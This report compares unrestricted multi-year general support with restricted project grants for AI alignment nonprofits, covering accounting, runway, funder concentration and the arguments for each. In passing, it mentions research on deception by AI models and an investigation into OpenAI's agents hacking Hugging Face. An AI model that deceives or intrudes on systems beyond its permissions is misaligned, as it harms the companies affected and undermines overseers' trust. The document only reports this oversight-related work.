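# Unrestricted general support and restricted project grants for AI alignment nonprofits

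## How alignment nonprofits are funded and what grant terms mean

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. AI companies, universities and dedicated nonprofits do this research, and the nonprofits rely mostly on grants from foundations and wealthy donors. A nonprofit may spend some grants on anything within its mission and others only on a named project. Grants last from a few months to several years. Funders and grantees disagree about which terms produce the most research for the money. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the terms mean, how they appear in a nonprofit's accounts, and how few funders set them.

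FAR.AI, an alignment nonprofit founded in 2022, has 15 researchers working on problems such as deception by AI models, according to its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It also runs workshops and a coworking space in Berkeley. The two big costs at a group like this are salaries and computing, which means rented processors and fees to AI companies for the use of their models. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder. Its *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, which closed in April 2025, lists both as research expenses, along with payments to companies that produce human-generated data. A group also has indirect costs, which don't come from any single project, such as rent, accounts, management and recruitment. These cause more trouble than their size suggests, because a grant for a single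 project often leaves most of them unpaid.

### Purpose, length and renewal

The phrase "flexible multi-year funding" combines two independent features of a grant, what the money can be used for and how long the grant lasts. People often forget a third feature, which is how the funder will decide on the next grant.

General support, also called unrestricted or core funding, is a grant that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. The recipient may spend a restricted grant only on the purpose, or in the period, that the funder names. A project grant is a restricted grant for one defined piece of work with its own budget and end date.

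A multi-year grant is money the funder commits at the outset for two years or more. Three one-year grants in a row bring in as much money as a three-year grant, but the group spends the first two years not knowing whether the next grant will come. Funders pay many multi-year grants in instalments, called tranches. If the funder releases a tranche only when the group meets a condition, funding for the later years is less certain than the grant's stated length suggests.

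Both restricted and unrestricted grants can be short or long. Suppose a foundation gives an alignment group $500,000 of general support for one year. The group can hire a researcher, pay its accountant or change its line of research, but it cannot promise the researcher a second year. Now suppose another foundation gives $1.5M over three years to build and maintain a test for deception in language models. The group can sign three-year contracts with the people who build the test, but it must ask the funder before moving any of them to a better problem.

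Actual grants also vary in length. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6M of general support over three years, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, got $11.5M of general support over two years, according to the funder's description copied in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Open Philanthropy also set a two-year term for a $500,000 project grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which covered stipends, software and computing for interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists a 12-month grant of $150,000 for "core support" in 2026.

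That last grant gives core support to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a programme that brings leading scientists together. The money is unrestricted within the programme but, on a plain reading, the institute can't spend it on anything else. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money for the investor Jaan Tallinn, does something similar. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $165,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, with Ashgro, Inc. as the receiving charity and "General support of Technical Research" as the purpose. Ashgro appears to be a fiscal sponsor here, a charity that takes in money for a project with no charitable status of its own. So it helps to check whether a general support grant covers a whole organisation or one unit inside it.

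Renewal is a funder's decision to give again when a grant ends. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, describes the funder's usual pattern as a first grant of $200,000 to $2M a year for one or two years, followed by a possible renewal, perhaps a larger one, once there is evidence of success. If the evidence comes early, the funder may add a "top up" before the first grant runs out. Past grantees return to the staff member who handled their last request. The SFF, by contrast, gives money through rounds in which part-time recommenders compare many applicants at once. Manifund reports that applications for the SFF's 2026 main round closed on April 22 and the recommendations came out on September 30, so a group relying on that round waited more than five months to learn its income.

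A funding gap is the time between the end of one grant and the arrival of the next. A funding cliff, which is worse, is a sudden large fall in income when a major grant ends or a major funder withdraws. Some funders reduce the harm with an exit grant, a last grant that gives the group time to find replacement funding or close in an orderly way.

Grant announcements often give only some of the terms. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported more than $70M over two years for Redwood Research, a technical alignment lab, and a $68M renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. The post does not specify whether either grant is general support.

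### How one funder draws the line

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, the earlier version of the call that closed in January 2026, invited four types of proposal: research projects, training or mentorship programmes, general support, and "other projects". It defined general support as unrestricted funding that organisations allocate "according to their own priorities and needs". Grants for "other projects" pay for specific, well-defined activities that are neither research projects nor training, so the main distinction is between general support and the other three types.

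Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for general support than for project grants because it considered a whole organisation broader and more complex to assess than one project. It expected a group's future plans to stay close to what the group had already done well, and said that groups whose plans departed from their record should apply for project grants. It also looked for up-to-date financial records and "appropriate runway", so a group that is nearly out of money is less likely to get the kind of grant that would help it most.

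An organisation's legal form also limits which type of grant it can receive. Open Philanthropy could give general support only to US charities (501(c)(3)s), their foreign equivalents, and US social welfare organisations (501(c)(4)s). It could give a restricted grant to a project inside a for-profit company, but expected to do so rarely. It also discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims.

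A funder can give unrestricted support and still have a view of what the group will do. Before giving the money, Open Philanthropy chose groups whose work over the next two years it thought it could predict. With a project grant, the grant terms limit how the group can spend the money.

These definitions come from a call for policy and governance work, but they also seem to hold for alignment research. Coefficient Giving's 2025 technical call offered grants for "discrete projects", typically lasting six months to two years, and general support for existing research nonprofits. Unlike in the policy call, Coefficient Giving warned of a higher bar only for new research organisations and new teams, not for general support to existing ones.

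### What the accounts show

United States accounting rules require nonprofits to report donor-restricted money separately from unrestricted money. Before 2016, nonprofits sorted their net assets (what they own minus what they owe) into three classes: unrestricted, temporarily restricted and permanently restricted. That year the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rules, cut the classes to two after complaints that the old model was complex and of limited use, the Journal of Accountancy reported. The before-and-after table in KPMG's *Defining Issues* (2016) shows that the board merged the two restricted classes into "net assets with donor restrictions". The other class is now called "net assets without donor restrictions", which the glossary in American Nonprofits' *ASU 2016-14 Are You Ready?* explains as money available for general operations.

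A restriction ends when the group does what the donor asked, or when the period that the donor named arrives. The accountant then releases the money by moving it from the restricted class to the unrestricted class. The accountants' guide *Simplification of net asset classifications is a breath of fresh air* describes this step as a reclassification. With a project grant, a release does not give the group free cash, despite how the word sounds, because the group releases the money by spending it. If the group pays a researcher $10,000 for work on the funded project, that payment releases $10,000 of the grant.

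When a donor gives a nonprofit money for a long-lived asset, such as servers, and attaches no other instructions, the nonprofit releases the restriction once the asset is in service. IAS Plus' *FASB overhauls guidance on presentation of financial statements for not-for-profit entities* notes that FASB withdrew the older option of releasing the restriction gradually over the asset's useful life.

Grant money meant for future years also counts as restricted, even if it is for general support. Suppose a funder promises a group $3M of general support without conditions, $1M for each of three years. The group records the whole $3M as income in the first year, less a small discount because some of it arrives later. It lists the $2M for later years under "with donor restrictions", although it may spend that money on anything once those years come. If the group spends $1M a year and has no other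 income, its accounts show a surplus of $2M in the first year and a deficit of $1M in each of the next two, even though the grant covers its spending in all three years. If the later years' money instead depends on a condition that the group might fail to meet, the group generally leaves that money out of its accounts until it meets the condition.

Only the donor determines whether money is classed as having donor restrictions. A nonprofit's board can set aside unrestricted money as a reserve against late or lost income. IAS Plus lists such decisions among the "self-imposed limits" that a nonprofit must disclose, but the money is still classed as being without donor restrictions because the board can reverse its decision.

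### Two kinds of runway

Runway is the number of months a group can keep paying its costs from the money it has. Dividing the bank balance by monthly spending, the usual way to calculate runway, gives the wrong answer for a group with project grants.

Suppose a group holds $2.4M, of which $1.8M is restricted to projects. It spends $200,000 a month and can charge $120,000 of that to its project grants, for the researchers and computing they cover. The other $80,000 goes to rent, management and other costs that no project grant pays for.

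| | All money | Unrestricted money only |
|---|---|---|
| In the bank | $2.4M | $0.6M |
| Monthly costs it has to cover | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Runway | 12 months | 7.5 months |

The apparent runway is 12 months. The unrestricted runway is the group's unrestricted money divided by the monthly costs that no project grant covers. That is $0.6M divided by $80,000, or 7.5 months. By then the group has spent $0.9M of its restricted money (7.5 months at $120,000) and has $0.9M left. This is enough to pay its researchers for another 7.5 months, but the group can't use it to pay the rent on their office.

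Another project grant does not help much. If a funder adds $1M for research the group already does, the apparent runway rises to 17 months, but the unrestricted runway stays at 7.5 months. The two figures match only when the restricted share of the money equals the share of spending that the group can charge to projects. Here that share is 60%, so the group would need $960,000 in unrestricted funds, $360,000 more than it has.

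Project grants that pay something towards indirect costs make unrestricted money last longer. The Foresight Institute, which funds AI safety projects among other things, capped overhead at 10% in a call that closed in October 2026, according to Manifund. If every project grant in the example paid 10% on top of project costs, the group would receive $12,000 a month towards the $80,000. Its unrestricted runway would grow to 8.8 months, and it would still have about $0.64M in restricted funds when the unrestricted money ran out.

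Even 7.5 months may be an overestimate if the $0.6M comes from the balance sheet rather than the bank statement. Net assets without donor restrictions can include things other than cash, such as servers that a group bought with its own funds. If $150,000 of the $0.6M were servers, the cash would last 5.6 months. Kahn Litwin, an accounting firm, observed that the old label "unrestricted" left organisations confused about whether the class meant money they could spend.

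### Who gives the money

The more funders a group can turn to, the less any one funder's terms matter. The table gives 2025 totals for the eight funders with a figure above zero in the November 1, 2026 edition of Manifund's digest. Manifund, itself a small funder, warns that the numbers are often best guesses from public information. The average grant is the total divided by the number of grants.

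| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant | Where the total comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1.8M | Public grant lists of two of its funds |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | no figure | | A staff member's post |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $0.4M | Published recommendations |
| Macroscopic | $30M | no figure | | A page on an online forum |
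| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | no figure | | Manifund's estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $0.4M | Its own announcement |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 projects | $0.04M | Its own data |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $0.06M | Public grants database |

The eight funders gave about $566M in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave 72% of that, almost seven times as much as the next largest funder. Without its money, the other seven would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did to reach the same total.

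Coefficient's 72% share is uncertain, but on any of the counts below it supplies around two thirds of the money or more. The $409M combines a fund for AI ($324M) with one for global catastrophic risks in general ($85M), some of which may have nothing to do with AI. Leaving out the second fund lowers the share to 67%. In a September 2026 post, Coefficient Giving counted $351M for technical safety, security and building up the field in 2025, which would make its share 69%. The figures for the other funders are less reliable. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no yearly totals, and some money appears twice, since one funder on the list may give through another. The table also leaves out governments, AI companies and several smaller foundations. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, gave $7M in 2025, though adding it lowers Coefficient's share by only about a point.

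The funders in the table are also less separate than they appear. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2026 Moskovitz became the SFF's second funder, Manifund reports, and he is paying for $29M of the $63M that the SFF's main round recommended. A group that Coefficient turns down may still get money from the same fortune through the SFF, where different people make the recommendations.

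Advice to donors is concentrated too. In its governance call, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) told applicants that it also advised more than 20 other philanthropists on grants, each of whom gave far less to the issue than it did. It said that, taken together, they did not act on most of its recommendations, but it put their 2024 giving in the area at probably more than $50M. It also told applicants that letting it share their proposals would make funding substantially more likely. Some money from other donors therefore reaches groups on the advice of Coefficient's staff.

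Of the seven smaller funders, only the SFF, Manifund and the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund took general applications as of November 2026. The 2025 totals for those three add up to about $42M. Longview and Macroscopic find most of their grants through their own research, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has no open application. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and field-building, so its choice between general support and project grants will determine the terms under which much of the field works.

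## The case for unrestricted multi-year support

Advisers to foundations have argued for years that funders should give longer grants with fewer restrictions. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *Flexible, Reliable Funding* (2025), a survey report from a US network of funders, calls multi-year general support "the best tool" for giving nonprofits the flexibility they need. The trust-based philanthropy movement holds that funders should trust grantees and share power with them. Philea's *Why funders engage with unrestricted funding and cost recovery* (2024), a piece from an association of European foundations, describes long-term, unrestricted support as one of the movement's key principles. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises foundations, supports the same kind of grant "when appropriate".

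Funders have partly adopted unrestricted multi-year support. In the 2025 survey by Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, the median funder gave 38% of its grant budget as general support, up from 20% in 2017, and 87% of funders made at least some multi-year grants. Grants that are both unrestricted and multi-year are less common. Philea's *Beyond trust* cites a 2023 survey by the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project in which 35% of funders said most of their grantmaking was both.

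Most of this advocacy concerns charities that serve communities. In AI alignment, one of the clearest public advocates is Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has evaluated applications for the SFF in three rounds. Alignment groups such as FAR.AI have also made parts of the case when announcing grants. Together, these advocates make five arguments, some for removing restrictions and others only for longer grants.

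### Who knows which work is worth doing

The first argument is that a research group knows better than its funder which work is worth doing. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *Flexible, Reliable Funding* (an older web page with the same title as the survey report) says, "Nonprofits know what they need to reach their goals". Exponent Philanthropy's *Multiyear Funding and General Operating Support* also says that nonprofit leaders are best placed to allocate money, and that general support reduces the pressure to design programmes around a funder's priorities.

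For unrestricted support to work in alignment research, the group has to see things the funder can't and want roughly what the funder wants. There is decent evidence that funders lack the time to look closely. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, writes that even after working well beyond the required hours, he could not seriously investigate every promising application. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, tells candidates that they would likely move more than $30M in their first year, and plausibly more than $100M. A grantmaker handling that much money can't also check whether each experiment is a good idea.

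But a funder with little time may also struggle to judge a whole organisation, which Open Philanthropy considered harder to assess than a single project. General support has the advantage that the funder judges the organisation once, rather than each time it wants to try something new.

The second argument is that a project grant commits a group to a plan, and AI can change a lot before the grant ends. For example, Coefficient Giving reports that in 2026 Redwood Research's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody could have put that investigation in a proposal a year earlier. A group funded through project grants would have needed a funder's permission, or spare unrestricted funds, to do the same.

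New AI capabilities also change what organisations need to spend money on. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a new alignment organisation that wants to use AI systems to do part of its theoretical research. It argues that the best models have only recently become good enough to make real progress on theory. If that's right, a theory group that budgeted for mathematicians and little computing could now need to spend more of its money on computing.

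Funders can restore some flexibility by changing a grant after they make it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large US health funder, converted many project grants into general support, according to Grantmakers for Effective Organizations. So the argument that groups need unrestricted money because their plans change is strongest when a funder is slow to approve changes. If a funder answers such requests within days, a project grant restricts the group much less than its terms suggest.

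### Overheads and job offers

A nonprofit has to pay for management and operations, such as accounting, but no one covers these costs if every funder pays only for projects. A group with some general support can use it for these costs, but then its general supporters are subsidising other funders' projects.

In the runway example, project grants would have to exceed project costs by 67% to cover everything the group spends, far more than the Foresight Institute's cap of 10%.

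Restrictions also create some overhead, because staff have to track and report on each grant separately. Rendel, an advocate quoted in Devex's *Why more foundations should give unrestricted funding*, argues that unrestricted money cuts the time and cost of reporting and lets senior staff and trustees focus on the mission instead of donors' competing demands.

Project grants could also solve most of the overhead problem by paying their full share of rent and management. Part of the wider movement asks for this, including the Bridgespan Group's Pay-What-It-Takes and Philanthropy California's Full-Cost Project, which the Stanford Social Innovation Review lists alongside the Trust-Based Philanthropy Project. The need to pay for operations is therefore a good argument against project grants that underfund overhead, but a weaker one against project grants in general.

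The fourth argument is that multi-year support helps nonprofits hire. Many alignment researchers could work for an AI company, which can offer high pay, shares and a job with no end date. A nonprofit with ten months of money can offer a permanent contract, but a sensible candidate will ask how it will pay salaries after that. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists "competitive, long-term positions" among the things FAR.AI's new commitments make possible. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

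Candidates consider pay as well as job security. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to consider larger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for talent. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but won't match the equity that leading AI companies offer. A longer grant can make a nonprofit job more secure, but it can't close that gap in pay.

The length of the grant makes the promise of employment credible, so a three-year project grant can work about as well as three years of general support if the researcher stays on the project. Exponent Philanthropy makes a similar point about planning, arguing that when general support lasts only a year, leaders still spend much of their time on fundraising and renewals.

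### Freedom to publish unwelcome results

An alignment group may find that a popular safety method doesn't work, or that a company's model is less safe than the company claims. If the group needs approval for each new project, it has a reason to avoid results that would annoy the approver. OpenGlobalRights' *How to grapple with undue funder influence*, which collects recommendations from 30 people at a digital rights conference, describes the same worry about nonprofits funded by governments and companies.

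Mowshowitz thinks the damage starts well before anyone suppresses a result. Researchers who must keep justifying their existence choose work that outsiders can easily judge, which he calls "a severe warping effect". They also lose the confidence to take on ambitious projects. His own anonymous backers give him essentially unconditional support, and he says he feels no pressure to keep it by making his work easy to judge. His experience is relevant, but he is one writer with unusually generous donors. His recommendation is also mainly about individuals whom a donor already trusts, and in the same essay he praises funding for specific projects that lack only money.

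A funder that gives unrestricted support still has power over the next grant, because a group with two years of funding has to ask the same funder for a third. Having several funders may help more. FAR.AI links its independence to a "diverse funding base", which includes philanthropic funders and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. Resolution, by contrast, starts with Coefficient Giving as its only funder and hopes to raise money from others later. Neither FAR.AI nor Mowshowitz gives an example of a group holding back a result to please a funder, so it's hard to tell how often this happens in alignment research.

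### What the funders actually give

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes closest to giving unrestricted support as a rule. All 88 entries in its 2025 recommendations list "General support" as their purpose. In 48 of them that is the whole description, while the other 40 also name a programme, a team, a researcher or a group that another charity hosts. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) uses the same wording. About 86% of the 2025 money went to work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

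The Survival and Flourishing Fund also sets no reporting requirements and generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards, although the organization that pays out the grant may ask for reports.

Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grants give groups much more freedom in spending than certainty about future funding. SFF's 2025 list doesn't give grant lengths, and groups must apply again for every round. The fund warns that past funding doesn't guarantee future funding and that each round has different recommenders. A group could do excellent work and still lose its funding because the new recommenders may take a different view.

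In 2025 the fund also introduced matching pledges, which pay out only as a group raises donations elsewhere. Many applicants chose to take part of their funding this way because it improved their evaluation. These pledges made up $9.7M of the $34.3M that the fund recommended, and they were far more important for some well-known AI safety groups. In the table, the early grants are "speculation grants", which the fund awards quickly before a round ends.

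| Group | Total recommended | Early grant | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1,607,000 | $215,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $205,000 | $928,000 |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $200,000 | $719,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $120,000 | $428,000 |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $70,000 | $206,000 |

Of the total the fund recommended for these five groups, 82% was conditional on their attracting outside donations. The groups could spend the money on anything within their missions but could not count on all of it when planning the year.

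Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives a mixture of grants. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) and *SeedAI* (2025) record general support for a London research centre and a US policy group. Another Open Philanthropy entry covers Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The next table lists these with other large grants.

| Grantee | Date | Amount | Length | General support? |
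|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Initiative for Safe AI | March 2025 | $1.6M | Not stated | Yes |
| SeedAI | March 2025 | $1.6M | Not stated | Yes |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2025 | $11.5M | Two years | Yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Not stated | $3M | Two years | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact | Reported in 2026 | $25.6M | Three years | Yes |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Over $70M | Two years | Not stated |
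| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68M | Three years | Not stated |
| Resolution | 2026 | Up to $160M | Not stated | Not stated |

Three of these grants, to a think tank, an advocacy group and a training organisation, are clearly both unrestricted and multi-year. The two technical alignment labs in the table, Redwood and Resolution, received much more money, but neither grant was announced as general support. Resolution's $160M also consists of a base of $108M and another $52M that depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing it needs.

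Open Philanthropy's public database doesn't allow a reliable count of how many technical AI safety grants are general support, or how many run for two years or more. The entry for the London Initiative for Safe AI, for example, has fields for the focus area, organisation, amount and award date, but none for the type or length of the grant. Some entries mention the length in their description, but others don't.

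Counting grant titles would not solve the problem either. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists $1,557,000 for Timaeus under "Operating Expenses", which is probably close to general support but isn't called that. Open Philanthropy also gave the RAND Corporation, a research institute, $5M to spend at its president's discretion, which is similarly hard to classify. Project grants can also last several years. The same funder gave the University of Texas at Austin $1.65M over three years for research led by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

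### When advocates would give it

Few advocates want funders to give unrestricted money to everyone. Philea's *The Cycle of Unrestricted Funding* lists what a funder should look for before inviting a group to apply: a strategy that fits the funder's own mission, a mature relationship, and good reason to think flexible money suits the purpose. The funder then checks the group's governance and finances. Coefficient Giving's governance call, as copied by the grant-search site Granted AI, offered general support to established organisations with a proven track record.

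Philea also says that the funder and grantee may agree on a few broad objectives, but that the funder shouldn't ask for detailed reports that in effect bring back project restrictions. It suggests a five-year grant with a serious review in year three, when the funder can deepen its support, change the terms or start planning its exit. It considers three years too short to see real change in an organisation and still leave time for a responsible exit.

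Philea acknowledges that these conditions can keep money circulating among trusted organisations and make it hard for new ones to get in, if funders invite only groups they already know. It suggests open calls as an alternative, with tests of "readiness" that don't indirectly exclude newcomers. Some promising alignment groups are only months old, so strictly requiring a track record would exclude many of them from the kind of support that advocates consider best.

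### The worry about mission drift

Critics of unrestricted giving worry that a group will drift from the work the donor meant to fund. FAR.AI's plans show how easily this could happen without anyone behaving badly. It intended to hire more technical researchers, but also to launch a technical governance division, support more than 20 fellows a year and expand its workshops. All of this fits its mission, but a donor who gave general support because of FAR.AI's research on deception might have preferred to fund more of that research and would have no right to insist on it.

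The OECD's *No Strings Attached* (2024) examines grantmaking as a contract in which the donor pays now, the group decides later, and the two may want different things. Suppose a donor gives $1M for one line of research and the group moves the money to another. If the donor would value the new work at $1.5M, a restriction would have prevented a $0.5M gain. If the donor would value it at only $0.5M, a restriction would have prevented a $0.5M loss. On these numbers, general support is the better choice if the donor would approve of more than half of such changes. If the bad changes were worth nothing to the donor, the threshold would rise to two thirds.

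Advocates reply that a funder can choose groups whose changes it would mostly approve of, which is why they ask for a track record and a mission close to the funder's. Rendel asks, "If you don't trust the organization you're funding, why trust a project they're running?" That's a fair challenge to a funder who doubts a group's honesty or competence, but it's less convincing when the funder doubts the group's priorities. A donor can reasonably trust a group to do excellent interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models) and still think its policy work is a mistake.

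Another reply is that some apparent drift comes from the group learning something. When MIRI moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication, a donor who wanted theorems had reason to be disappointed, but one who wanted lower risk from AI might have agreed with the change. Advocates see this freedom to change direction as a large part of the value of unrestricted support.

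If the donor dislikes the group's new direction, they can decline to renew, but longer grants delay this remedy. Under Philea's five-year model, the main chance to reconsider comes in year three, a long wait in a field where plans may be out of date within months. The SFF's yearly applications let donors leave much sooner, but they take away the security that multi-year support is meant to provide.

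The reply therefore depends heavily on funders choosing well at the start, and alignment funders now have less time to choose. Coefficient Giving has shortened its grant investigations, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10M for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Resolution's grant took six weeks. The organisation was too new to have much of a track record, although its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was already an established alignment researcher.

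## The case for project grants and short terms

A funder with six weeks to judge a new organisation can make the decision easier by funding one project, with an agreed budget and end date, and leaving everything else for later. Funders that do this give most of their reasons in their rules for applicants.

### One piece of work

Under its 2025 technical call, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.1M to Redwood Research for collaborations with external researchers, according to Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. A funder can want that work without having a view on Redwood's other research, its management or its plans to grow. Open Philanthropy probably had no serious doubts about Redwood, since it gave Redwood more than $70M in 2026, but a funder with doubts could have made the same $1.1M grant.

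A project grant is most useful to a funder who agrees with only part of a group's work, such as a donor who wants to pay for FAR.AI's research on deception but not its governance division. But FAR.AI may respond by spending more of its other money on governance.

Project grants can also go to companies, which Open Philanthropy's governance call excluded from general support. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Nemesys Insights LLC alongside several universities.

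### People new to the field

Most advocates of general support want to see a track record first. A funder can take a chance on a newcomer more cheaply with a small project grant.

Partly for this reason, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, in July 2025. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* invited researchers from many fields who "may have never considered this topic before". The winners described in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They plan to use the economics of rules and incentives to control advanced AI, and will study whether deliberately making an AI system forget things could help. General support would make little sense here, because the money goes to a university, whose mission covers far more than alignment.

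AISI was more cautious about people new to research itself. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with a host organisation, though AISI could match an independent researcher with a host. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* also excludes training and the legal costs of setting up a new organisation. The fund was therefore much more open to an economist with no background in alignment than to a recent graduate who wanted to start a lab.

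The Long-Term Future Fund served people earlier in their careers. EA Funds' *We fund outstanding projects focused on social impact*, the application page for that fund and its sister funds, says that individuals can apply and that grants are usually between $5,000 and $100,000 and made within 21 days. A few thousand dollars can pay for a month or two of work, which is enough for a funder to judge whether to support someone further.

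That route has narrowed, though. After a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds prioritized registered charities and told individuals to allow extra time. The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing, and its successor is starting with about $1M, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. That would pay for about 17 grants of the old fund's average size in 2025.

### Comparing proposals

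A funder can ask everyone who proposes a project the same questions about what they will find out, by when and at what cost. Comparing FAR.AI with Epoch AI as whole organisations is harder because they do such different things, though the SFF's recommenders make comparisons like this every year.

The Alignment Project shows how selective such a competition can be. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the total. The funded projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

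Applicants had to pass tests of relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness, and their team's ability to deliver. An AISI researcher helped each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal, but a separate panel judged it so that the researchers couldn't vote for proposals they had come to like.

A fixed selection process also lets other donors add money without picking the winners. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5M and said its money would not influence the existing selection process, Business Today reported. This gives some protection to a researcher whose results embarrass OpenAI, because OpenAI does not decide alone whether to fund the next project. However, UK AISI allowed each funder in the coalition to score applications by its own criteria, so the protection depends on OpenAI keeping its word.

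### Accounting for public money

The SFF's money comes from private donors, so it can choose not to track what its grantees do. A government department must be able to explain to taxpayers what it bought. When an applicant asked whether the Alignment Project's money was an unrestricted gift or a contract, UK AISI replied that it was typically neither, but a grant under an agreement that set out milestones, deliverables, monitoring and a payment schedule.

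UK AISI pays for staff time on a project only if the host can document it with a full audit trail. Hosts must keep receipts for travel and deduct the resale value of equipment from its cost. They can't budget for contingencies or spend the money on lobbying. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the group reports on its milestones. If a group can't finish the project, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back.

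These rules show that someone worked on the project, but not that it was worth doing, because a team can reach every milestone and learn nothing important. AISI's Challenge Fund, a separate programme described in UK AISI's *Grants*, also asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Whether the research depended on the grant is closer to what a taxpayer would want to know, but receipts can't prove it.

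Payment in arrears also favours groups that already have money. If a project costs £40,000 a month, the group has to find at least the first £40,000 itself, and more if AISI takes time to approve the report. A small nonprofit with no reserve might win the grant and be unable to start. AISI will consider one advance payment, but only in exceptional cases.

### The value of being able to stop

The best argument for short terms is that most research ideas don't work out, and a funder that has paid only for the first stage can keep the rest of its money.

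Suppose a $2M research project has a 30% chance of proving worth continuing, and the first $0.5M of work is enough to find out. The funder can pay the full $2M at the outset, or pay $0.5M first and the other $1.5M only if the first stage succeeds. The second plan costs an average of $0.5M + 30% × $1.5M = $0.95M.

| | All at the outset | In two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of one line of research | $2M | $0.95M |
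| Average cost per success | $6.7M | $3.2M |
| Lines that $20M can start, on average | 10 | 21 |
| Expected successes from $20M | 3 | 6.3 |

Staging saves $1.05M on average, which is the 70% chance of failure multiplied by the $1.5M held back. The saving grows when success is less likely or when the funder can hold back more of the money.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research, pays for large multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts or grants, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It expects to continue if the work goes well, but the later years "are not assured". Schmidt Sciences says this benefits both sides because it can adapt the terms as circumstances change, and because gifts usually involve less paperwork than traditional grants.

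Funders have another reason to prefer short projects if they expect very powerful AI soon. Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025) prioritizes work with concrete results within one to three years, because work that takes longer may arrive too late to help.

The calculation assumes that a group paid in full at the outset would keep spending on research that had failed. A group with a $2M project grant might well do that, because the terms tie the money to the project, but a group with $2M of general support could drop the failed research after $0.5M and spend the other $1.5M on something better. If the funder valued that new work as much as the next grant it would have made, staging would save nothing. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument against long restricted grants than against general support.

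It also leaves out several costs, starting with the harm to hiring. One applicant asked Schmidt Sciences whether its yearly payments meant that postdocs could be offered only one-year contracts. It answered that it can pay for specific posts several years up front when a university requires this, as under French law. It did not offer the same to teams that wanted to recruit better candidates.

If weaker recruitment cut the staged plan's chance of success from 30% to 20%, the plan would cost $0.8M on average, or $4M per success, still less than the $6.7M per success of paying everything at the outset. The chance would have to fall to just below 10% before paying everything at the outset produced more successes for the money.

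Cost per success matters only if the funder has other good projects to spend its savings on. The staged plan saves $1.2M but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points. If the funder has no other good projects, staging is a bad trade when a success is worth more than $12M to it. Staging therefore makes most sense when the funder has little money and many good proposals.

The calculation also uses a fixed 30% chance, but expecting a review may push a group towards the safer, easily judged research that Mowshowitz warns about.

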